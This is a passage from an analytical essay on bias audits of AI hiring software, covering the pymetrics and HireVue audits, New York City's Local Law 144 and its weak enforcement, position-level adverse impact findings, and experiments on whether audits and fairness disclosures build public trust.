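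*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, these four did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) describes an open letter in which many members of the research community behind the FAccT conference criticised pymetrics for marketing the work as a "third-party audit" when the company had funded it and its employees had co-written the paper. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) urged the conference to develop ways of managing conflicts of interest beyond asking authors to disclose their funding.

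The dispute was partly about the meaning of "third-party". *Who Audits the Auditors?* reserves the term for outsiders who have no contract with the company and calls paid outsiders "second-party" auditors. By that definition, neither ORCAA nor the Northeastern team was a third-party auditor. Many people use the term for any outside auditor, including a paid one, so pymetrics's description was defensible, but a reader could easily take it to mean that pymetrics had not paid the auditors.

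Wilson and colleagues made a serious argument for accepting payment. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, hardly anyone could afford to do them, and much of the work would fall on unpaid graduate students. Brookings judged their audit far more thorough than HireVue's and said it provided "a meaningful level of public transparency", but noted that it gave no bias figures for the finished models. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) also treats the audit favourably, as an example of a company answering for its promises.

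### Audit washing

Critics use the term "audit washing" for an audit that makes a system or company look more thoroughly checked than it is. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices* summarises the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* as arguing that many audits give false assurance because companies either assess themselves or have outsiders assess them against the company's own goals instead of independent standards.

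Audit washing can occur even when an audit's findings are correct and the system is unbiased. HireVue's assessments may well have been fair, and nobody has shown that ORCAA's conclusions about them were wrong, but HireVue implied more in its announcement than ORCAA had found.

The pymetrics audit is harder to judge. The auditors tested the company against a goal it had chosen, but the goal came from federal guidelines, and they published a long list of what they had left out. It seems unfair to call this audit-washing. Still, "pymetrics passed an independent audit" is much easier to remember than a list of exclusions, and employers and applicants are more likely to hear the shorter version.

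Misleading publicity also hurts other companies. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, told The Markup that plenty of people would call anything an audit and "rake in cash with no standards". If outsiders can't tell a careful audit from a superficial one, they have no reason to trust the careful one more, and companies have less reason to pay for it.

Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity runs a certification course for AI auditors, dismissed both the HireVue and pymetrics reports in HR Brew as "a consulting gig". He wanted independent standards, certified auditors and "no feedback loop" to the company. A feedback loop can help applicants, because a company that hears about a problem early can fix it sooner. But if the company can make repairs before anyone publishes, outsiders can't tell whether the system was fair all along or needed a lot of work. One solution would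 be to let the company make repairs and publish the results from before and after.

Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown University fellow who had testified in favour of New York City's audit bill, thought waiting for perfect standards would be a mistake. He said companies could start by checking the four-fifths rule, which he called "good enough for right now". New York roughly took this approach.

### What New York City's Local Law 144 requires

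New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers automated tools that score, classify or rank people for hiring or promotion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer is responsible for meeting this requirement, but the company that sells the tool may arrange the audit and share the results with its customers. The auditor may charge a fee but must not have helped develop the tool and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the seller.

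The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the selection rates and impact ratios by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will consider. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, but the city's 2023 rule does not require the employer to provide an alternative. A general notice on the jobs page of the employer's website is enough, and it need not include the audit results.

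The law sets no failing score. An employer breaks the law by using an unaudited tool or by not publishing the audit results, but it may publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could try to use the published figure as evidence. The law therefore relies on publicity, which can work only if employers publish the results and someone reads them.

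Much also depends on the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may exclude some of its past data, such as a particular period, if it discloses the exclusion. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits done under the law while building a compliance tool for their auditing company, Eticas. The problems they list include unreliable data and incomplete coverage of demographic groups.

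Some companies did respond with more extensive audits. In January 2023, HireVue hired DCI Consulting Group to test its game-based and interview-based algorithms by race, gender and the combination of the two, for several job levels and uses. As described, the audit went well beyond the single use that ORCAA had examined, and HireVue promised to publish the results on its website.

### Few published audits and little enforcement

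In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check whether each of 391 employers had posted an audit and a notice, to see what a job seeker would find. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The remaining employers may not have been breaking the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The city's definition makes this easy, because a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders can't check how employers use their tools, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call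 this "null compliance".

The published audits are hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.80. This may mean that most of the tools are fair, but it could also happen if employers with bad results did not publish them.

In a hypothetical group of 100 employers, 60 have tools with ratios above 0.80 and 40 have tools with ratios below it. If half of the first group but only one in twenty of the second publish their audits, the public sees 32 audits, and 30 of them (94%) show ratios above 0.80, even though 40% of all the tools fall below it. Employers' discretion has made Local Law 144 work more like a voluntary scheme, although it appears to require every employer to publish.

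Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including people who did the audits, and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition of a covered tool. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers identified four roles that auditors played. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, but they help explain why Wright and colleagues found so few audits.

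Enforcement did little to fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants who never see a notice have no reason to think that software was involved. Those who do want to complain may not get through, since 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline did not reach the right place.

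The department had also checked 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These are only potential violations because of the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, but the difference is still too large to give much confidence in the department's original check.

The fines are also low, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. A large employer that is unlikely to be caught could easily lose more by publishing an embarrassing ratio than by paying a fine.

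The law was still the main American example in 2026. Its requirement to publish impact ratios comes from city rules, so it doesn't depend on the federal guidelines that the Justice Department attacked in June. Employers also face pressure from the courts. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job seeker claims that Workday's screening software led to rejections from more than 100 positions because of race, age and disability. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law. Sarah Bana, who studies hiring algorithms at Chapman University, told HRD that for now "everything feels quite voluntary".

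### How an overall pass can hide bias in particular jobs

Bana co-wrote *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which news reports call the Stanford study. The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, had screened all the applications.

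Across all the records combined, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90 (0.525/0.583), well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had published similar overall results.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if its impact ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. By this standard, 10.6% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Because many of these positions were popular, together they received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most successful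 group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two jobs each attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 | 51 of 200 | 0.85 |

In job 1, people in group B are half as likely as those in group A to get through. In job 2 they do slightly better than group A, whose ratio is 0.83. Combining the jobs partly offsets the gap in job 1, so group B's overall ratio of 0.85 passes. If the software treated the groups alike, a gap as wide as the one in job 1 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, but one as wide as the overall gap would occur nearly a third of the time. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would therefore have little reason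 to look further.

The extra selections in job 2 do not help someone who applied for job 1. American guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, because employers hire people for particular jobs.

Combining results across jobs can even reverse the result if the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose job 3 selects 60 of 100 people from group A and 135 of 300 from group B, while job 4 selects 60 of 300 from A and 15 of 100 from B. Group B has an impact ratio of 0.75 in both jobs. But most of group B applied for job 3, which is easier to get, so an audit that combined the two jobs would show group B with the advantage, with 37.5% selected compared with 30% of group A.

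Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms by chance, so the researchers corrected the pymetrics results for this. Without the correction, the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6%. Missing data is a more serious worry, because only about 40% of applicants had stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions as a result, partly because they left out any position with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. They are probably right about the count, but nobody can check whether applicants who did not state their race fared like those who did.

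The researchers acknowledge that their study covers a single company and that games may behave differently from software that reads CVs. They also couldn't tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. So they found adverse impact, which can justify an investigation, but did not establish that anyone broke the law.

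These results are consistent with the Northeastern audit, even though it took place during the period the records cover. The auditors checked that pymetrics tested its models on the bias group, which came from its general database. People who apply for a particular finance or warehouse job may play the games differently, so a model can pass when tested on the bias group and fail on the actual applicants. The yearly checks on deployed models might have caught this, but the audit did not cover them. The auditors also saw files from seven client projects, while Bommasani and colleagues had records on 1,746 positions. It is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

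Pymetrics apparently knew that jobs need separate tests. Its documentation, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, called for a separate analysis of each combination of position and location. But an employer or applicant who took the 2020 audit as an assurance about real outcomes in a particular job was relying on something the auditors had never tested.

New York's law has the same weakness. An employer can rely on an audit that combines data from many employers, provided it has contributed its own data or hasn't used the tool before. A reassuring figure on an employer's website may mostly describe other employers' jobs. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data into one calculation, and that its guidance does not address the difference between overall and position-level ratios. They recommend that auditors measure every position separately. Some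 groups would then be very small, so it would make sense to publish the overall figures as well.

Pymetrics deserves some credit for this evidence, because it gave the researchers access under an agreement that did not allow it to edit, restrict or veto their work. This was much riskier for the company than either of the 2020 audits, so according to the signalling theory it should be stronger evidence of good faith. The resulting paper showed adverse impact in the company's models. Bommasani and colleagues worry that this will lead other companies to withhold their data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

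### Whether applicants came to trust employers more

HireVue and pymetrics were trying to reassure employers at least as much as applicants. Wilson and colleagues write that pymetrics planned to distribute the audit report to its clients, and MacCarthy told HR Brew that a demonstration of validity and low bias would be "a great selling point" to potential clients. If the audits built trust, some of it may have been among employers deciding whether to buy the software, which would do little to reassure the applicants it screens.

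None of the studies of Local Law 144 compared applicants' trust before and after the law took effect. Wright and colleagues came closest to the applicant's point of view by having students look for the audits. They concluded that the law had limited benefit for ordinary job seekers because the information was hard to find and use.

An effect would probably have been hard to detect in a before-and-after survey anyway. Suppose reading a notice raised an applicant's trust by ten points on a 100-point scale, which would be a lot. If applicants found notices at only 3.3% of employers, as the students did, average trust would rise by about a third of a point. Ordinary changes in the news about AI or the job market could easily hide a difference that small.

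## Experiments that told people an audit had taken place

We can't tell from New York's law whether bias audits build trust, partly because so few job seekers came across one. In an experiment, researchers can make sure that people read about an audit. They write two versions of a text that differ only in whether a company had its AI audited, give each version to a random half of the participants, and ask everyone how much they trust the company. Because the halves are chosen at random, a large difference between their answers is almost certainly due to what the text said about the audit.

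Only a few experiments mention an audit without giving its results. These are the closest to the symbolic argument, and the one that fits it best used job adverts.

### Job adverts that mentioned an audit

Xiong and Kim, in *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI*, describe three online experiments with adverts from a fictitious company that used AI in hiring. They took two measures from New York's rules: a third-party audit of the AI, and making information about it available to candidates. Because participants might not know the rules or want a job in New York, the adverts presented each measure as voluntary. This suits the symbolic argument, which is about what people infer when an organisation chooses to check its AI.

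Some adverts also said that using AI, or doing without it, would make hiring faster or slower, or reduce or increase unconscious bias. One advert warned that recruitment would be slower without AI and added, "We have a third party audit our AI use to ensure ethical hiring practices." Xiong and Kim measured participants' attitudes to the company, their trust in it, and whether they would speak well of it to friends and family.

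The Page Center, a research centre at Pennsylvania State University, funded the project and lists the resulting journal article as *Who wants to be hired by AI?*. In their summary for the centre, Xiong and Kim report which adverts did better but give no sample sizes or effect sizes.

Participants trusted the company more when its advert included either an audit or an offer of information than when it mentioned AI without either. When the advert was about faster hiring, they favoured the audit over the offer of information. When it was about bias, the offer of information improved attitudes, trust and word of mouth more than the audit did.

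The result for the adverts about bias matters most here, because a company can hardly publish a bias audit without raising the subject of bias. These adverts are closer to a real audit notice than the adverts about speed, in which readers can take an audit as a general sign of a careful employer. In the adverts about bias, the audit was the less effective of the two measures.

The audit may still have raised trust compared with no reassurance, but we can't tell from the summary, which compares no reassurance with the two measures combined. Suppose, with invented scores on a seven-point scale, that an advert about bias scores 4.0 for trust with no reassurance and 4.8 with an offer of information. An audit score of either 4.4 or 3.8 would be lower than the score for information, but 4.4 would mean the audit raised trust and 3.8 would mean it lowered it.

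The comparison also uses a baseline advert that discloses the company's use of AI. If this disclosure lowers trust, an audit might restore only some of it, and people could trust a company that said nothing about AI more than one that announced an audit.

Xiong and Kim conclude that applicants are largely sceptical of AI's ability to reduce unconscious hiring bias, even when a third party audits the AI. Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler similarly found, in a study of nearly 250 people, that applicants will not believe hiring managers who try to convince them that AI is unbiased, and may even resent the attempt, the University of Kansas reports in *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*.

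This suggests that participants may have doubted the adverts' claim more than the audit. The adverts linked AI to less unconscious bias in hiring, a bold claim that an audit for "ethical hiring practices" supports only vaguely. A notice with a much smaller claim, such as "we check whether our software treats ethnic groups differently", might do better, and this would be easy to test.

Another possible explanation is that applicants worried about bias can use information about what the software assesses to decide whether to apply. To rely on an audit, they have to accept the judgement of a stranger whom the company picked.

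Either way, the result weakens the argument that the trust earned justifies processing sensitive data. A company can explain what its hiring software measures and how recruiters use the scores without knowing anyone's ethnicity. If offering this information earns more trust than an audit when people are thinking about bias, the company has a less intrusive way to reassure them. Someone defending the use of sensitive data could reply that the most useful information would include the software's results for each ethnic group, which requires that data. But the adverts apparently earned trust just by promising information.

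### Self-audits and external audits

A larger survey experiment, with 3,002 people, covered AI audits more generally. Participants rewarded firms for performing audits but valued self-audits less than external ones. The study was presented to the Midwest Political Science Association in 2026, but so far only a short conference abstract is public, and it gives no effect sizes.

The study used two designs to answer different questions. In an informational treatment, researchers give only some participants a piece of information and compare the two groups' answers. This can show whether learning about audits changes what people think. In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between profiles of, say, two companies whose features vary at random. If a feature makes no difference, people will choose the profiles that have it about half the time, whereas if they choose those profiles 60% of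 the time, the feature counts in a company's favour.

A conjoint is good at ranking features but can reveal less about overall trust. If people gave a company 50 points out of 100 for trust with no audit, 45 with a self-audit and 48 with an external audit, most would choose the externally audited company over the self-audited one, even though both audits had lowered their trust. Researchers can avoid this by including companies with no audit among the profiles. The abstract's statement that firms are rewarded for audits suggests some comparison of this kind, but it does not attribute the finding to either design.

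The missing effect sizes matter because a sample this large can detect very small effects. If the researchers split 3,002 people into two equal groups, and answers on a 100-point trust scale had a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 1.8 points would be statistically significant. A company would probably not commission an audit for a difference that small, and a legislator should probably not relax a data protection rule for it.

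The preference for outsiders fits other evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for third-party audits of leading AI companies, cites polling in which Americans prefer independent expert evaluation of AI to companies' self-assessment, and even to direct government testing. It also cites research from several industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone. Signalling theory predicts the same preference, since a biased company can more easily pass an audit it runs itself.

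But people may disagree about who counts as an outsider. The pymetrics audit led to a dispute over whether a paid auditor is a third party, and Raji and colleagues note that usage of the term varies. If specialists can't agree, survey participants are likely to fill in the details themselves, and some will imagine an auditor with no obligations to the company.

HireVue and pymetrics paid their auditors, so an experiment that tells participants only that an audit was "external" can't predict how the public would react to audits like theirs. Researchers could find out by telling some participants that the company chose and paid the auditor. If an external audit then earned no more trust than a self-audit, much of the trust that external audits earn would depend on people not knowing about this arrangement.

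The kind of outsider may matter too. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked the US public about ways to govern AI. Respondents preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships, even though they had rated American dominance in AI as very important. Overseeing AI differs from auditing one company's software, but the answers suggest that people care about more than whether the overseer is outside the company.

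More evidence on AI audits may appear soon. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists several 2025 conference talks on how audits and ethics commitments affect public trust in AI, and a paper under review, *Responsible AI Commitments Build Consumer Trust*. The title indicates a positive effect, though committing to behave responsibly takes much less effort than carrying out an audit.

### Standards set outside the company

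Companies often choose the standards they are audited against. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, tested whether people care where a company's standards come from. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore each graded 40 short descriptions, or vignettes, of AI companies. The first 13 were for practice, although participants didn't know this, which left 27 grades per person and 16,200 in all.

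Each description consisted of five statements, with no company name or story. Each statement had three versions, which the researchers ranked from worst to best. In the statement about standards, the company followed its own internal standards, national industry standards or international ones. The other statements covered how well the company explained its technology, whether it considered the benefits for society and listened to customers, what data it trained its AI on, and how well the AI handled complex environments.

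| Feature of the company | Gain in grade, middle version | Gain in grade, best version |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how its technology works | 0.87 | 1.82 |
| Considers society and customers | 0.69 | 1.52 |
| Follows standards from outside | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Quality of training data | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Copes with complex environments | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The gains are relative to the worst version of each statement. A company with the worst version of every statement had an estimated grade of 2.9, and one with the best versions had about 7.0. International standards contributed 0.62 points of that 4.1-point difference, or about 15%.

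Most of the gain came from moving from internal to national standards, and international standards added little more. This resembles the preference for external audits over self-audits. But participants were told only who had written the standards and that the company followed them, not whether anyone had checked. Audits are supposed to verify such claims, and people may rate a company less favourably when they have only its word that it follows a standard.

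The ranking of features also depends on how much the researchers made the versions of each feature differ. The worst company for transparency gave no explanation, while the worst one for standards still followed its own internal code. If the worst version had been a company with no standards, the gain from outside standards would probably have been larger. The results therefore don't show that explaining an AI system builds three times as much trust as following international standards.

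Another result is less encouraging for a company that wants to earn trust by testing carefully. Participants gave higher grades to companies that explained their technology, although they read no explanation and had no reason to think they would understand one. Prissé and colleagues conclude that the public act of explaining is itself reassuring, which is almost exactly what van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius mean by a symbolic effect.

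The researchers also ranked a small training dataset designed for the task as best, partly because poor data can carry human biases into an AI system. Participants preferred a large amount of public data, and the designed dataset didn't increase their trust. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people didn't understand the issue, which is unsurprising since the statements never mentioned bias. The public may reward the visible parts of good practice while overlooking what determines whether the software is fair.

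Some features reinforced each other. Full explanations had a larger effect when the company also listened to its customers. Prissé and colleagues interpret this as people believing what a company says when its actions support it. An audit announcement might likewise have a larger effect when the employer already answers applicants' questions, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

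### What voters made of election audits

Election officials, like companies, hope that audits will build trust. After a vote, they recount a sample of the ballots and compare the result with the original count. American election officials widely believe that this makes voters more confident in the outcome. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) tested that belief in experiments on 2,000 Americans.

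In the first experiment, everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. One group was told nothing more. A second group was also told that an audit had taken place and had not changed the outcome. The other two groups were told the same, and that the audit had found a difference in the total vote, of 0.02% for one group and 1% for the other. All four groups rated their confidence in the election in three ways.

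| What people learned about the audit | Right candidate won | Election accurate and secure | Votes counted as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| It confirmed the outcome | +0.005 | −0.011 | −0.012 |
| It also found a 0.02% difference | +0.060* | +0.040 | +0.028 |
| It also found a 1% difference | +0.055* | +0.022 | +0.029 |

The figures are changes in confidence relative to the first group, and asterisks mark the two statistically significant ones. Hearing about an audit that simply confirmed the outcome made no detectable difference to any of the answers. This counts against the symbolic argument, because these people were told that the audit turned out well, and many companies tell the public less than that.

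The audit may still have had an effect. With a standard error of 0.027, the true change in the first answer could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.05 and +0.06, so the experiment could have missed a benefit as large as those it found in the other groups. Jaffe and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Traugott and Conrad in which telling voters about an audit did increase trust in the accuracy of the results.

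Oddly, people became more confident that the right candidate had won when they were also told about errors. Perhaps a specific number made the audit seem more real. The number may also have been better than people expected, since only about a third of respondents thought that officials miscount fewer than 1% of ballots. But the effects are weak. Only two of the table's nine comparisons were significant, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

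The second experiment was a conjoint. Participants saw three pairs of counties and chose the county in each pair with the more reliable election result. The descriptions varied six features, including who did the audit, how many ballots it covered, how many errors it found and what happened to the results.

Publication had the largest effect. People were most confident when officials posted the results publicly and least confident when they didn't release them. Confidence also rose when audits covered 10% of the ballots and fell when they covered 1%. The number of errors had no consistent effect. Confidence was slightly above average in counties where the audit found 10 wrongly counted ballots, and average where it found 0 or 100.

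Jaffe and colleagues conclude that how officials conduct an audit matters much more than what it finds, unless it finds exceptionally large errors. They chose error counts of 0, 10 and 100 because real audits rarely find more than a dozen errors and almost never more than 100. To test more extreme results, they also asked about an imaginary election that one candidate had won by 1,000 votes, with an audit that changed the count by 10, 100 or 500 votes.

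It seems risky to apply this conclusion fully to bias audits. An election audit gives a definite answer to the question voters care about most, which is whether the right person won. Once they know that person did, they can sensibly ignore 100 miscounted ballots. But if a bias audit finds that a hiring tool picks people from one group three-quarters as often as people from another, that figure is the main finding, and there is no correct overall outcome that would make it reasonable to ignore.

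The preference for publication seems more likely to carry over. Here too, people responded to a description: they read that a county had posted its results but never saw the results themselves. An employer might therefore gain trust by publishing figures that almost nobody reads. That would be good for the public if it let a few journalists and researchers read the figures carefully, but less so if the employer gained the same trust by publishing a selective summary.

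Audits by an outside contractor also increased confidence, while audits by state or local officials made no clear difference. The word "contractor" makes it fairly clear that the auditor was hired, so people don't seem to insist on unpaid auditors, at least in elections.

But this average combines different responses from Republicans and independents, who strongly preferred outside contractors, and Democrats, who trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this split to events in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired outsiders to review the 2020 presidential vote. Democrats quickly attacked the Arizona review, by a company called Cyber Ninjas, as partisan. If a couple of notorious cases can change how millions of people see outside auditors, one well-publicised scandal about a paid AI auditor could also greatly reduce the trust people now have in careful ones.

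### From survey answers to real applicants

All of these experiments made sure that people came across the audit. The fictitious job advert had only a few short sentences, one of them about the audit, whereas a real applicant might skim several pages of duties, benefits and legal notices. The election study suggests that people take in little about audits outside an experiment. When asked how often they had heard about election audits, respondents most commonly answered "fairly often", but about half said they didn't know how many states perform them.

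The companies in the job adverts and vignettes also had no track record. Readers with no reason to suspect a company may give it the benefit of the doubt when it mentions an audit. HireVue announced its audit after a federal complaint and months of criticism, and people who had followed that story would have started with a much lower opinion of the company. Years of publishing honest audits could also raise people's trust in a company. Experiments in which people read one advert once can't measure either effect or show whether trust survives a news story that contradicts the audit.

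The experiments mostly compare people who were told about an audit with people who were told nothing about one. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an election in which officials explicitly did no audit. People who were told nothing could reasonably assume that an audit had happened, which would make the effect of mentioning one look small. People may also interpret silence differently over time, because applicants have more reason to wonder about an employer without a published audit once most other employers have one.

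Participants who grade 40 AI companies that differ in only five ways can also soon work out which answers the researchers consider good. Prissé and colleagues worried that some people might give high grades to please the experimenter, so they measured how generous each participant was in two economic games and adjusted for it. This accounts for people who give every company high grades, but not for people who raise their grade whenever they see the word "international" because they think they should.

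What people say they would do can also differ from what they do. Xiong and Kim asked participants whether they would speak well of the company, which is easy to promise. Applying for a job takes time and gives the employer personal data, so it is a better measure of trust if trust means accepting a risk. However, a person can distrust an employer and still apply because they need the work.

Employers could test whether mentioning an audit changes behaviour by adding a line about it to a random half of their online adverts and counting the applications. Suppose 20% of the people who open an advert apply, and the line raises this to 21%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the employer would need about 25,600 readers for each version. If the line raised the rate to 22%, about 6,500 per version would be enough. A large job site could reach either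 number, but most academic researchers would find it much easier to ask a few hundred people how they feel.

Even a good field experiment would not show whether the trust was deserved. An invented company is neither fair nor biased, so nobody can say whether participants were right to trust it. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews experiments in economics and finds that people may avoid useful AI systems because they distrust the institutions behind them, but may also rely too much on faulty systems. To test whether audits help with these problems, researchers could build a fair system and a biased one, show participants an audit of each, and record which system they chose. The audits would be useful if they moved people towards the fair system, but if they moved people towards both equally, they would only be making them less careful.

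Finally, an average can hide a loss of trust among the people the audit is meant to reassure. In the election study, Republicans and Democrats reacted in opposite ways to the winner's party, and the two reactions cancelled out in the overall figures. Applicants from different ethnic groups could also react in opposite ways to a hiring audit. If an audit notice raised trust by 3 points among the 80% of applicants in the majority ethnic group and lowered it by 6 points among the other 20%, average trust would still rise by 1.2 points. The employer could then report that audits build trust, even though the notice had reduced trust among the applicants with most reason to fear discrimination.

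## Experiments that told people what a fairness test had found

People who read a full bias audit learn its findings, which may affect their trust more than knowing that somebody ran a test. If the invented hiring company published its audit, applicants would learn that its software selects people from group B only three-quarters as often as people from group A. In several experiments, researchers showed people figures like this and measured whether they still trusted the system or wanted to use it.

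### A financial app that worked better for men

In *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users*, Draws, Szlávik and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 489 people in an online experiment run in June 2019. Participants imagined that their bank offered an "AI advisor" that recommended savings plans and investments. They read that the balances of customers who used it grew by an average of 20% a year, compared with 10% for everyone else. They then rated how much they trusted the advisor to make correct recommendations and said whether they would use it.

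On the next page, participants saw the growth for men and women separately and answered the same questions again. The average for users was still 20%, but each of four randomly chosen groups of participants saw a different split between men and women.

| Growth for male users | Growth for female users | Participants | Switched from "would use" to "wouldn't" | Switched from "wouldn't use" to "would" |
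|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 124 | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 15% | 121 | 9 | 1 |
| 30% | 10% | 121 | 23 | 1 |
| 35% | 5% | 122 | 16 | 1 |

Learning about a gap made people less willing to use the advisor. It also lowered their trust, but when Draws and colleagues compared the groups in pairs, only the group told about the most extreme gap trusted the advisor significantly less than the group told about equal treatment. In that group's scenario, women would have been better off without the advisor. The experiment can't show whether a gap of 25% to 15% lowers trust a little or not at all.

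Trust seemed to fall as much among men as among women, although the researchers had expected them to react differently because only women lost out. Women did see less benefit for themselves as the gap grew, while men's view of their own benefit stayed the same. The finding on trust is not firm, because each group had only about 60 men and 60 women, and a statistical comparison favoured "no difference between the sexes" by less than four to one.

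Men may have objected to the unfairness, perhaps because they were thinking of women they know, or they may have concluded that the advisor was unreliable. The trust question was about correct recommendations, and software that earns half its users 5% when they could get 10% without it is making bad ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The first row of the table matters most to a company with a fair system. Of the 124 people who learned that the advisor served men and women equally well, only two changed their minds and decided to use it, and one changed their mind and decided not to. Many of the 124 may have already said yes, or already assumed that the advisor was fair. They had also answered the same question moments earlier, for a payment of ten cents, and may not have thought about it again.

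### When the biased system pays more

Unlike the financial app experiment, *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) let people choose between a fair system and a biased one. In the main experiment, 1,326 people in the United States each chose 48 times between two investment models. One paid men and women the same return, while the other favoured one sex but paid more on average. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%.

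Gaba and colleagues treated the choice of a model as a measure of trust. When people invested for themselves, they chose the fair model this often:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model favoured their own sex | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Biased model favoured the other sex | 49.6% | 68.5% |

Most people who stood to gain from the bias accepted it. Self-interest mattered less when people invested for a client whose sex they didn't know. In that case, if the biased model favoured their own sex, the share who picked the fair one was 35.0% among men and 41.6% among women. If it favoured the opposite sex, the shares were 41.7% and 58.4%. Women also explained their choices more often than men did by comparing how unequal the two models were.

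A man can think less of a system and still pick it because it pays him more, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that men lost trust in an advisor that favoured them. Draws and colleagues asked for an opinion, while Gaba and colleagues asked people to choose between returns. Neither group of participants had real money at stake, so the choices are only a rough guide to what people would do with their savings. If the difference between opinions and choices is real, though, published evidence of bias could damage a system's reputation among the people it favours without making them stop using it.

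The size of the bias also mattered. In a second experiment, with 410 people, the fair model always returned 50%. The share of participants who chose it was 25.7% when the biased model returned 55% to one sex and 65% to the other, and 58.0% when the biased model returned 35% and 85%. Choosing the biased model in the first case is easy to defend, because it returned more to both sexes. People seem to care about how well the worse-off group does as well as the gap between the groups, but an impact ratio measures only the gap.

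### How presentation changes the reaction

In the main experiment, Gaba and colleagues described the models to some participants in a sentence and to others in a bar chart. Those who read the text chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw the chart. The researchers think written numbers make a difference easy to work out, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar.

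The result differed slightly in the second experiment, which used eight wordings and four styles of chart. People chose the fair model 42.7% of the time with charts and 41.0% with text. Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments' results aren't comparable, because the second covered only two sizes of bias. That is reasonable, but it leaves little basis for a general rule that text makes people take bias more seriously than charts do.

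A short warning had a clearer effect. In a third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some with the message "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". People chose the fair model 38.0% of the time without a warning and 54.2% of the time when the warning appeared above the biased model. When the warning appeared above the fair model, people chose that model 25.4% of the time, even though the chart showed that the warning was wrong.

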